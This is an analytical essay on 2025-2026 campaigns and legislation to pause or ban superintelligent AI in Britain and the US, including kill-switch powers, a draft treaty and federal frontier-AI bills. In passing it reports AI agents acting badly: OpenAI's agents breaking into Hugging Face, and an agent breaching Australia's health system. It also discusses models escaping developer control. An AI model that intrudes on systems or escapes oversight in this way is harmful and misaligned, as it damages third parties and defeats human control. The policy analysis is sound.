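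Under the proposal, data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and practise using it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. They could challenge an order in the High Court, and after a shutdown they would have to fix the problem before restarting. The government would also have to report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ControlAI said it expected the amendment, if passed, to create the first legal definition of superintelligence.

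This was a moderate demand by the usual test, since companies could keep building until something went badly wrong. Eleven MPs backed it, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, but the government did not. By autumn the cyber security bill had reached the Lords, where members proposed shutdown powers again. The Cabinet Office then told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" because blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026).

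The amendment covered data centres in Britain, so the power it proposed would be useful if a dangerous system were running in one of them. The Cabinet Office was right that a British minister can't switch off a computer in California, but that objection is much stronger against a national ban on superintelligence, because a superintelligence built abroad would be just as dangerous to Britain.

### Sobel's bill and its second reading

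On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It would also let the state monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources a developer could use to build superintelligence.

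Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. Sanders and Casar's American bill instead defines it by comparison with human cognitive performance. Sobel's definition avoids an argument about how to measure general intelligence, and it would leave most specialised scientific AI alone. But somebody would have to judge whether a system could defeat the authorities before it tried to, which would require a mature science of testing that Westover thinks auditors lack.

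Sobel told MPs that Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union, and described superintelligence as a rogue power inside the country's data centres. He made a case about sovereignty and national security that hardly depended on the word "extinction".

The government refused its support the same day. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) notes that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government again replied that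 the bill was not the right approach.

Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher (an MP who is not a minister or opposition spokesperson) make a short speech proposing a new law. Its second reading, the first full debate, was due on 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills have even less chance of passing than other private members' bills, because bills from MPs who win an annual ballot take priority. According to Parallel Parliament, the rest are unlikely to progress unless they are high on the day's list or nobody objects. It is unclear whether the Commons reached Sobel's bill on 13 November.

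### Burnham's four guardrails

In September Burnham told MPs that AI posed risks to national security but could also be "the source of solutions", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He had already given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. By 30 November he was much more alarmed, warning the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was at a "tipping point" and that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, 2026).

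10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the international agreement he wanted, which he called a Manchester Compact after the city hosting the G20 summit in November 2027. It had four guardrails:

- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
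- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Reporting and outside checks are standard moderate demands. None of the guardrails is a ban, though the first, like Russell's request for proof of safety, could amount to one if governments took it literally. Burnham did not draw that conclusion. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent testing.

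The letter's signatories had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency, and he put AI at the top of its agenda. But he attributed his alarm to the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies, not to Parliament. He also cited a recent attack on the government's welfare department that he believed had used AI tools. The campaign may have prepared MPs to welcome his plans, but it is hard to show that it led to those plans.

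In the same month, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a position between his and Sobel's. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, it wanted a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator that could pause risky training, demand independent proof of safety claims and prohibit deployment. The cross-party committee's proposal was at least as strong as the binding regulation in ControlAI's original statement.

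### What the signatures say about credibility

Levin predicted that people who bring extreme ideas to policymakers lose credibility, and that their allies lose some too. ControlAI's campaign is the best British test of this so far. More than 100 politicians signed a statement about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of his claim.

The 48.5% rate is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI says it contacted all UK lawmakers, and by May it had met about one in ten. Anyone who found the subject ridiculous could ignore the email without being counted as a refusal. Some who did engage were already worried. Lord Fairfax told the Lords that he had first spoken about AI there in his twenties, after reading a book on the subject. ControlAI could measure this effect by mentioning extinction in a random half of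 its invitations and comparing acceptance rates.

Backbenchers also risk little by signing. Ministers have to defend the policy, answer to the Treasury and deal with Washington, and collective responsibility stops them backing a bill that the government opposes. The 15 former ministers who signed the September letter no longer faced these constraints. lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers might have seen the group as too extreme, which would support Levin, but the gap could equally reflect the companies' money and ControlAI's decision to concentrate on Parliament.

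The events of 2026 cannot explain the early signatures, because ControlAI had all 125 before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Those events probably did help with the harder request. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, credits the public outcry over Coxon's resignation and notes that the letter to Burnham followed three days later. But Sobel introduced the bill on the day Coxon resigned, and ControlAI had drafted it before then, so the resignation can at most have added signatures.

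About 75% as many politicians signed the September letter as had signed the milder statement at Westminster by May. If they were mostly the same people, ControlAI moved most of its supporters from regulation to a ban within a few months, as its strategy of raising awareness first was meant to do. But some supporters had milder aims. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign in the Lords, did not mention a ban when she described success to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* She described it as investment in British AI, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails".

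The Jakarta Post considers the move into national security more important than whether Westminster passes the ban, because governments will accept higher economic costs to address a security threat. This suggests another explanation for ControlAI's success. The group put extinction in its opening sentence, but its supporters argued mainly about security, sovereignty and cyberattacks, which politicians already knew how to discuss. The campaign shows that the word "extinction" did not drive politicians away, but it does not show that the word persuaded them.

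There is little sign that the demand for a ban hurt milder proposals. Tarassenko, who had called a moratorium unenforceable, later proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, and he cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason. In September another former minister, Darren Jones, called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence but stressed that he did not want "a ban on innovation". Neither man seems to have worried that Sobel's bill would make him look extreme. The obstacle to their proposals was the government, which had still not introduced the binding regulation that Labour promised in 2024.

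## The call to prohibit superintelligence and the US bill that followed

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter, published the international call that Sobel signed that year. Its 30-word demand is for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably".

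Besides Prince Harry, Bannon and Rice, the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, a friar who advised the pope on AI, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of China's best-known computer scientists. More than 100,000 people eventually joined them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, though all three had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

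Russell said the proposal was not a ban, or even a moratorium, in the usual sense, but only a request for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. He has a point, since governments also forbid new medicines until someone shows that they are safe. But drug regulators have a procedure for deciding this, and nobody has said which scientists would have to agree about superintelligence, or how many could disagree without breaking the consensus. The second condition, public support, is separate from safety, so voters could refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered harmless, perhaps because it would take their jobs.

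The 2023 letter's proposed halt on training anything beyond GPT-4 would have interrupted projects already under way, but companies could have expected to restart them after about six months. The 2025 demand to prohibit superintelligence concerned systems that nobody had built, and it had no end date. A company might have complied for years without cancelling anything, then been unable to go further for decades.

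### A draft treaty

The 30-word statement did not explain how anyone would enforce a prohibition. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only if developers declared them and accepted monitoring. Inspectors can't count operations unless they know where the chips are, so governments would have to locate their AI chips and move large clusters into registered buildings. This would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly half a million dollars in total. Many university laboratories have equipment above that threshold.

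A cap on computing power becomes less effective as programmers learn to get more from the same hardware, so the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. This ban would be the hardest part to police, because a better algorithm can start as one person's idea. Scher and his colleagues would rely on several imperfect methods, including whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

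A technical body set up by the member states would verify how companies used the chips, and each government would use its own intelligence services to watch the others. Scher and his colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away. They conceded that better algorithms could undermine it and that the political will for it did not exist.

### What the Act would ban and pause

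Sanders's March 2026 bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, would have stopped construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Its opening findings cited both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. On 3 September he announced a bill aimed at the technology itself, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

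Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. The pause resembles the 2023 demand, and the ban resembles the 2025 demand but omits its two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition of superintelligence during September. The summary that Sanders and Casar first published included systems able to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the introduced version covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Under the earlier wording, a regulator could have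 argued that OpenAI's Astra was already illegal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the day of the announcement that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person.

The newer wording still doesn't specify whose abilities a system has to surpass. A model could outperform the average adult in most fields long before it outperformed the best specialist in each. Someone would also have to list the fields that count. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide how broad the advantage must be before it becomes unacceptable.

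The alternative test is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, which depends partly on what people connect it to. The same model might not count in a laboratory but count once it has access to a power grid. A specialised model that designs viruses might also count, even if it could do nothing else.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has a narrower definition. According to the summary on Congress Docket, a system must be able to operate autonomously over the long term, exceed human performance across domains and potentially modify itself to escape human control, so outperforming people would not be enough to qualify. Precision matters especially in Sanders and Casar's bill because people could go to prison for breaking it, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give fair notice of what it forbids.

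### Which models the pause would catch

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure every year. The estimates below come mostly from the research group Epoch AI and are approximate because many developers don't publish their figures.

| Model | Approximate training operations | Treaty draft (limit of 10²⁴) | Sanders and Casar's pause (10²⁵) | State disclosure laws (10²⁶) |
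|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Allowed with monitoring | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Covered | Not covered |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁶ | Forbidden | Covered | Covered |

The threshold is about half the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so the pause would start at a slightly lower level than the one the 2023 signatories wanted. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

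Training at this scale is no longer especially expensive. Meta reported using about 31 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 8 million hours and cost around $16 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. The California legislature put a $100 million cost floor in SB 1047 to reassure startups, but many of the companies it meant to exempt would have to stop under the federal bill.

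DeepSeek-V3 would fall below the threshold, although it performed about as well as much more expensive American models when it came out. Other developers can copy its methods, so a secretary who wanted to keep covering dangerous models might have to lower the threshold, while industry would press for a higher one. Under S. 2938, by contrast, the energy secretary could change the definition of an advanced system only with Congress's approval.

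According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was not already released. People could presumably keep using existing models. But unless the law made an exception for safety fixes, a company that discovered its model would help somebody make a weapon could not retrain it to refuse, and would have to add filters or withdraw it. Open-source developers would have the same complaint they had about SB 1047, since fine-tuning a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 405B would be illegal.

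### How the pause ends, and what happens to violators

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by appointing people who wrote lenient rules. The sponsors would probably dislike the quick end more.

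Afterwards, companies would need permission to develop or distribute advanced models and separate approval before deploying them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. Westover thinks auditors would handle this kind of licensing badly, though Sanders and Casar would keep the permanent ban in place whatever the auditors approved.

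Someone who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could forfeit property connected to the violation and lose its permission to operate. For comparison, the largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. American companies would have to stop without waiting for these efforts to succeed.

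### Congress after the midterms

The Senate sent S. 5493 to its commerce committee and the House sent H.R. 10538 to its oversight committee. By 2 December neither had become law. Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the Senate bill had not moved since September. Both bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation. Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants it at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has supported similar proposals, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI. He won't control the commerce committee, so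 he would need its chair's help unless he redrafted the bill to go to a different committee.

The new majority will still need sixty Senate votes to end a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 ruled out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, one of the milder requirements in Sanders and Casar's bill. The realistic purpose of reintroducing the bill before 2029 is to make candidates state their positions.

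Some people inside the AI companies would like a prohibition. The Associated Press quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supported the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their employers have not endorsed the bill.

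### Did campaigners move the window?

Elmore, who was told in 2023 that a pause was all but impossible, argued in June 2026 that the Overton window had shifted. She said AI had become a leading concern for voters, and she cited Mitt Romney, the former Republican presidential candidate, who had called the risk of extinction from AI the country's "highest and most urgent national priority". She considered the White House's use of export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's newest model a partial pause. She also cited the former White House AI adviser who once wanted to "let the private sector cook", because he had shared an article arguing that companies should stop immediately if their executives' warnings were true.

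Some of these examples are stronger than others. Romney is a poor example of a convert, because he was already working on legislation about extreme AI risks in 2024 and had left the Senate by the time he made the remark. Officials imposed the export controls on national security grounds, without accepting the case for a pause, and lifted them within weeks. The former adviser, David Sacks, had long accused Anthropic of scaremongering, so he may have been daring the executives to stop or admit that they were exaggerating. Elmore also says that a pause polled well right after the 2023 letter. If so, the public had accepted the idea before she started campaigning, and what has changed is how much voters care about AI and how openly politicians discuss it.

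The obvious rival explanation is that companies frightened people without campaigners' help, through incidents and their executives' warnings. The incidents can't explain everything, because Elmore wrote a month before the Hugging Face break-in, Sanders had introduced his data centre bill in March, and ControlAI had collected its 125 British signatures by May.

The industry's warnings are harder to rule out, because executives had been talking about extinction since at least 2023. Sanders relied on them heavily. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quoted messages OpenAI's agents had exchanged during the break-in and promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not make it safe. The sponsors said their bill would hold the companies "to their words". Critics of scaling policies had feared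 that such promises would reassure legislators, but Sanders used them as a standard the companies had failed to meet.

Sanders's speech on 2 December, in which he called AI a national emergency, followed the same pattern. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he listed cyberattacks and outages, including a breach of Australia's health system by an OpenAI agent, and quoted Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Musk. Hinton and Bengio are experts who also signed the call for a prohibition, so their influence can't be cleanly divided between scientific warning and advocacy.

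Comparing legislators would give a better answer than arguing about dates, because all of them heard about the break-in but campaigners had briefed only some. Suppose, using invented figures, that support for a ban rose from 10% in June to 30% in September among briefed legislators, and from 2% to 12% among similar legislators who had not been briefed. The events would account for a rise of about 10 points in both groups. The briefed group's additional 10 points would suggest that briefings had prepared people to react to the events, and its 8-point lead in June would suggest that briefings had also worked beforehand. The method fails if the legislators who accept briefings are already more worried, but campaigners could solve that by inviting legislators in random order.

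The kind of demand that gains support also helps show why support grew. If frightening events were the cause, legislators should have become more willing to support audits, licences and bans at about the same time. If calls for a ban made stricter demands more acceptable, moderate politicians should have started to ask for more after somebody openly demanded a ban, and in the same places. A quiet year would also provide evidence, because support that depends on incidents should fade when they stop, while people who have accepted an argument usually keep most of their new opinion.

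Local anger about data centres is a third possible cause. Voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting them in November, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), and Sanders told the Senate that this was an "unmistakable message". But someone who votes against a data centre may be thinking about noise or electricity bills and have no opinion on superintelligence.

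### Good policy and bad politics

Someone can want a pause and still think it unwise to ask for one. Leicht makes the fullest case for this view in *Press Play To Continue*, a response to Sanders's data centre bill. He also thinks a pause would be bad policy, but he addresses readers who care mainly about catastrophe.

He starts by noting that Sanders and populist Republicans like Hawley often agree, for instance on capping credit card interest, but that their joint ideas seldom become law. "Clown cars rarely fit 60 U.S. Senators," he writes. Moderate legislators distrust anything that both fringes like, and they can condemn the pause to show that they support innovation without losing anything. Within hours of the data centre bill, Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected it, with phrases like "idiocy" and "China First".

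Leicht thinks a positive radical flank effect is therefore unlikely, because it requires moderates who share the radicals' aims and offer a gentler version. In the spring of 2026 he saw none. By the autumn there were several. Newsom wanted a power to order emergency shutdowns, Amodei wanted waiting periods, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a federal law on frontier AI. These proposals may all be responses to the summer's events, so they don't prove that Sanders helped, but they weaken Leicht's claim that there were no moderates to benefit.

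Repudiation is also weaker evidence than Leicht suggests. Moderates who benefit from a radical flank will usually attack it, because the contrast makes them look reasonable. Amodei rejected a pause in the same document in which he proposed making companies wait up to 90 days. Repudiation would be damaging if a legislator opposed audits because they reminded him of a ban, and Leicht gives no examples of that.

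Leicht is more persuasive about what a successful pause campaign would achieve. Groups worried about jobs, energy prices or the power of technology companies are larger than groups worried about extinction. When they bargained over the details, the provisions that safety advocates care most about would be the easiest to drop. Politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries, so they would pass the domestic pause and leave the treaty for later. He considers that worse than no pause, since development would move to countries where American voters have no influence.

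His objection partly applies to Sanders and Casar's bill. The bill does more about the international problem than a ban on buildings would, but American companies would still have to stop first, and the government would only have to try to persuade everyone else. The sponsors could answer the objection by making the pause conditional on other countries joining, which would be in line with Christiano's preference for a worldwide pause over a Western one. But then China, or any other country on the list, could prevent the pause by refusing to join.

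Advocates can also try to avoid political resistance by asking for the same thing in milder words. People who oppose new housing in England usually ask for protected countryside, affordable homes and proper consultation instead of opposing houses outright, and together these conditions can stop a project. Russell's description of the 2025 call similarly presents a prohibition as a safety requirement. But the successful campaigns against genetically modified crops and nuclear power opposed the technology openly, so it isn't clear that advocates need to do this. Milder wording would also expose them to Leahy and Alfour's charge of dishonesty.

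### The objection about China

The most common objection to the bill is that China would continue developing AI. Leicht adds that the present situation is unusually favourable because democracies control most of the supply chain for advanced AI, several private companies compete at the frontier, and nobody can build a leading model without enormous, visible infrastructure. If the United States stopped, computing power, money and talent would move elsewhere. Export controls on chips, which Sanders has also proposed, would not stop supply chains from moving or foreign governments from pooling the chips they already have.

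Casar's answer is to pursue international agreements, as the United States did during the Cold War (Grabien, *Dem Rep. Casar*). One useful precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. But the two governments had negotiated for years before agreeing to the inspections, and each already had thousands of warheads, so neither was giving up a lead it expected to be decisive.

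Leicht's description of the industry supports Casar's position more than his own. If building a leading model takes enormous, visible infrastructure, inspectors can look for it, and the countries that make the chips can put pressure on any country that refuses to join a treaty. Leicht replies that a single refusal would be enough to defeat the treaty, because that country would become a haven for AI companies, and that the United States no longer has the influence to prevent every defection. He is probably right that a treaty would take far longer than a domestic law. The harm a single haven could do depends on whether the chipmaking countries stay in the treaty and on how quickly better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

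The objection also applies more strongly to the pause than to the ban. A pause on ordinary frontier models would make the United States give up products and military tools that China could go on improving, although Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect Chinese developers to slow down too. The ban would stop only a system that its sponsors believe nobody could control. If they are right, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and a Chinese government that understood this would have its own reasons to stop. People who think a careful American company could control a superintelligence believe the bill would let China gain an enormous advantage, so they disagree with Sanders first about whether the technology can be controlled and only then about China.

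## The 2026 bargaining over a federal frontier AI law

While Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence waited in committee, most of the bargaining in Washington concerned moderate demands. Legislators, companies and advocates argued about who would test frontier models, who could stop a dangerous one and how much the states could still do. The table compares five proposals from July to November 2026. Of these, only the FRONTIER Act has been introduced in Congress.

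| Proposal | Testing | Auditors | Power to block a model | Preemption | Rulemaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Developers assess catastrophic risks and publish reports | Yearly audits, plus government-licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | State rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Broad, but officials can only raise the size thresholds |
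| Senate talks, September | Developers show they are taking reasonable precautions | Government auditors could test products | Government, with a challenge in court | State rules on some catastrophic risks | Not reported |
| White House accord, 29 September | Companies' own internal controls | An external auditor | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's draft, published 16 October | Evaluators check models and practices | Self-certified, and the developer can pay them | Federal court only, if a catastrophe is imminent | As in FRONTIER, plus state orders suspending a model | Almost none |
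| Amodei's outline, 30 November | Compulsory, with risk assessments before training | Government or licensed evaluators, some embedded in companies | Government, for unacceptable risk | States largely free to go further | An agency could extend the waiting period |

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), so they split it up. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The public learned that week that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the sponsors had already done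 most of the drafting.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report with each new model. A company that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. Companies with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new under secretary of commerce.

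The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. But under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who expected a model to cure several diseases could therefore accept a sizeable chance of disaster, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

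The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a verifier that thought a catastrophe was imminent 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would bind the company on receipt and lapse within 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, but no court could suspend a provisional order unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

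The under secretary would also have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has no such minimums. The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so a company whose efficient model fell below the threshold would not be covered until Congress amended the law.

In exchange, states could no longer set their own disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirements for developers on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but the July bill's preemption section has no end date. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI and their protections for children. The AFL-CIO,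 the largest American union federation, had opposed any preemption of state power over AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the bill as the strongest yet at the federal level, but unlikely to make either safety advocates or big companies entirely happy. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has argued that nobody can control superintelligence, called it a "positive step". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supported it but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined bill might reach the House floor in December. Like the ban bill, it lapses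 in January unless Congress passes it first.

### The Senate talks and the White House accord

The Senate negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz of the commerce committee and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. By the next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described difficult negotiations ahead. Maria Cantwell, the commerce committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns.

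The senators were discussing a "duty of care", which would require companies to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* adds that the government could block unsafe models, companies could challenge the government in federal court, and the bill would override some state laws. Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, a question that the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047 had also left open.

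President Trump said on 14 September that existing law was enough, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the House speaker, had said the day before that Congress shouldn't rush, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Thune was more hopeful, telling Kight (2026) in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that the president was "not really dug in". But on 29 September Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might not introduce anything before the election.

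Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* summarizes a report in the Washington newsletter Punchbowl, whose sources said the three senators had been close to a deal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The sources are anonymous, the summary is second-hand, and negotiators whose talks have failed have reason to blame an outsider. Still, Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, fits the account on both points.

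Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on the day news of the stalled talks appeared. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord probably did not cause the stall, which came first, but it gave the senators a reason to leave the matter until after the election.

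### Anthropic's draft

In June, Anthropic had asked for more than either the accord or SB 53 contains. The framework it published alongside Amodei's essay called for compulsory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that a government agency could have blocked or withdrawn models that posed unacceptable risks, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. Companies would have had to publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

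On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's conditions for blocking a model. There would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only a federal court could issue a blocking order, after a petition from the Commerce Department.

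The draft's figures of 50 people and $1 billion drew a lot of criticism, but the stronger FRONTIER Act uses the same ones. Both took them from California's law, and both require the catastrophe to be imminent. The two differ mainly in who decides and what happens to the model in the meantime.

If evaluators found that a model gave amateurs real help with a dangerous virus, FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary suspend it the same day and defend the suspension at a hearing within weeks. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to convince a judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites an objection from Nathan Calvin, the general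 counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. Calvin noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. If the virus would take a year to make, the department might be unable to block the model under either bill, because a danger that far off may not count as imminent.

Under both versions, evaluators would depend on developers for their fees. FRONTIER would address this by licensing verifiers, requiring them to show independence from the industry, and revoking their licences if the models they approve turn out to have inadequate protection. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that auditors would then compete to offer companies the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. He added that Anthropic may trust itself to choose a strict auditor, but he doubted that it trusted OpenAI to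 do the same.

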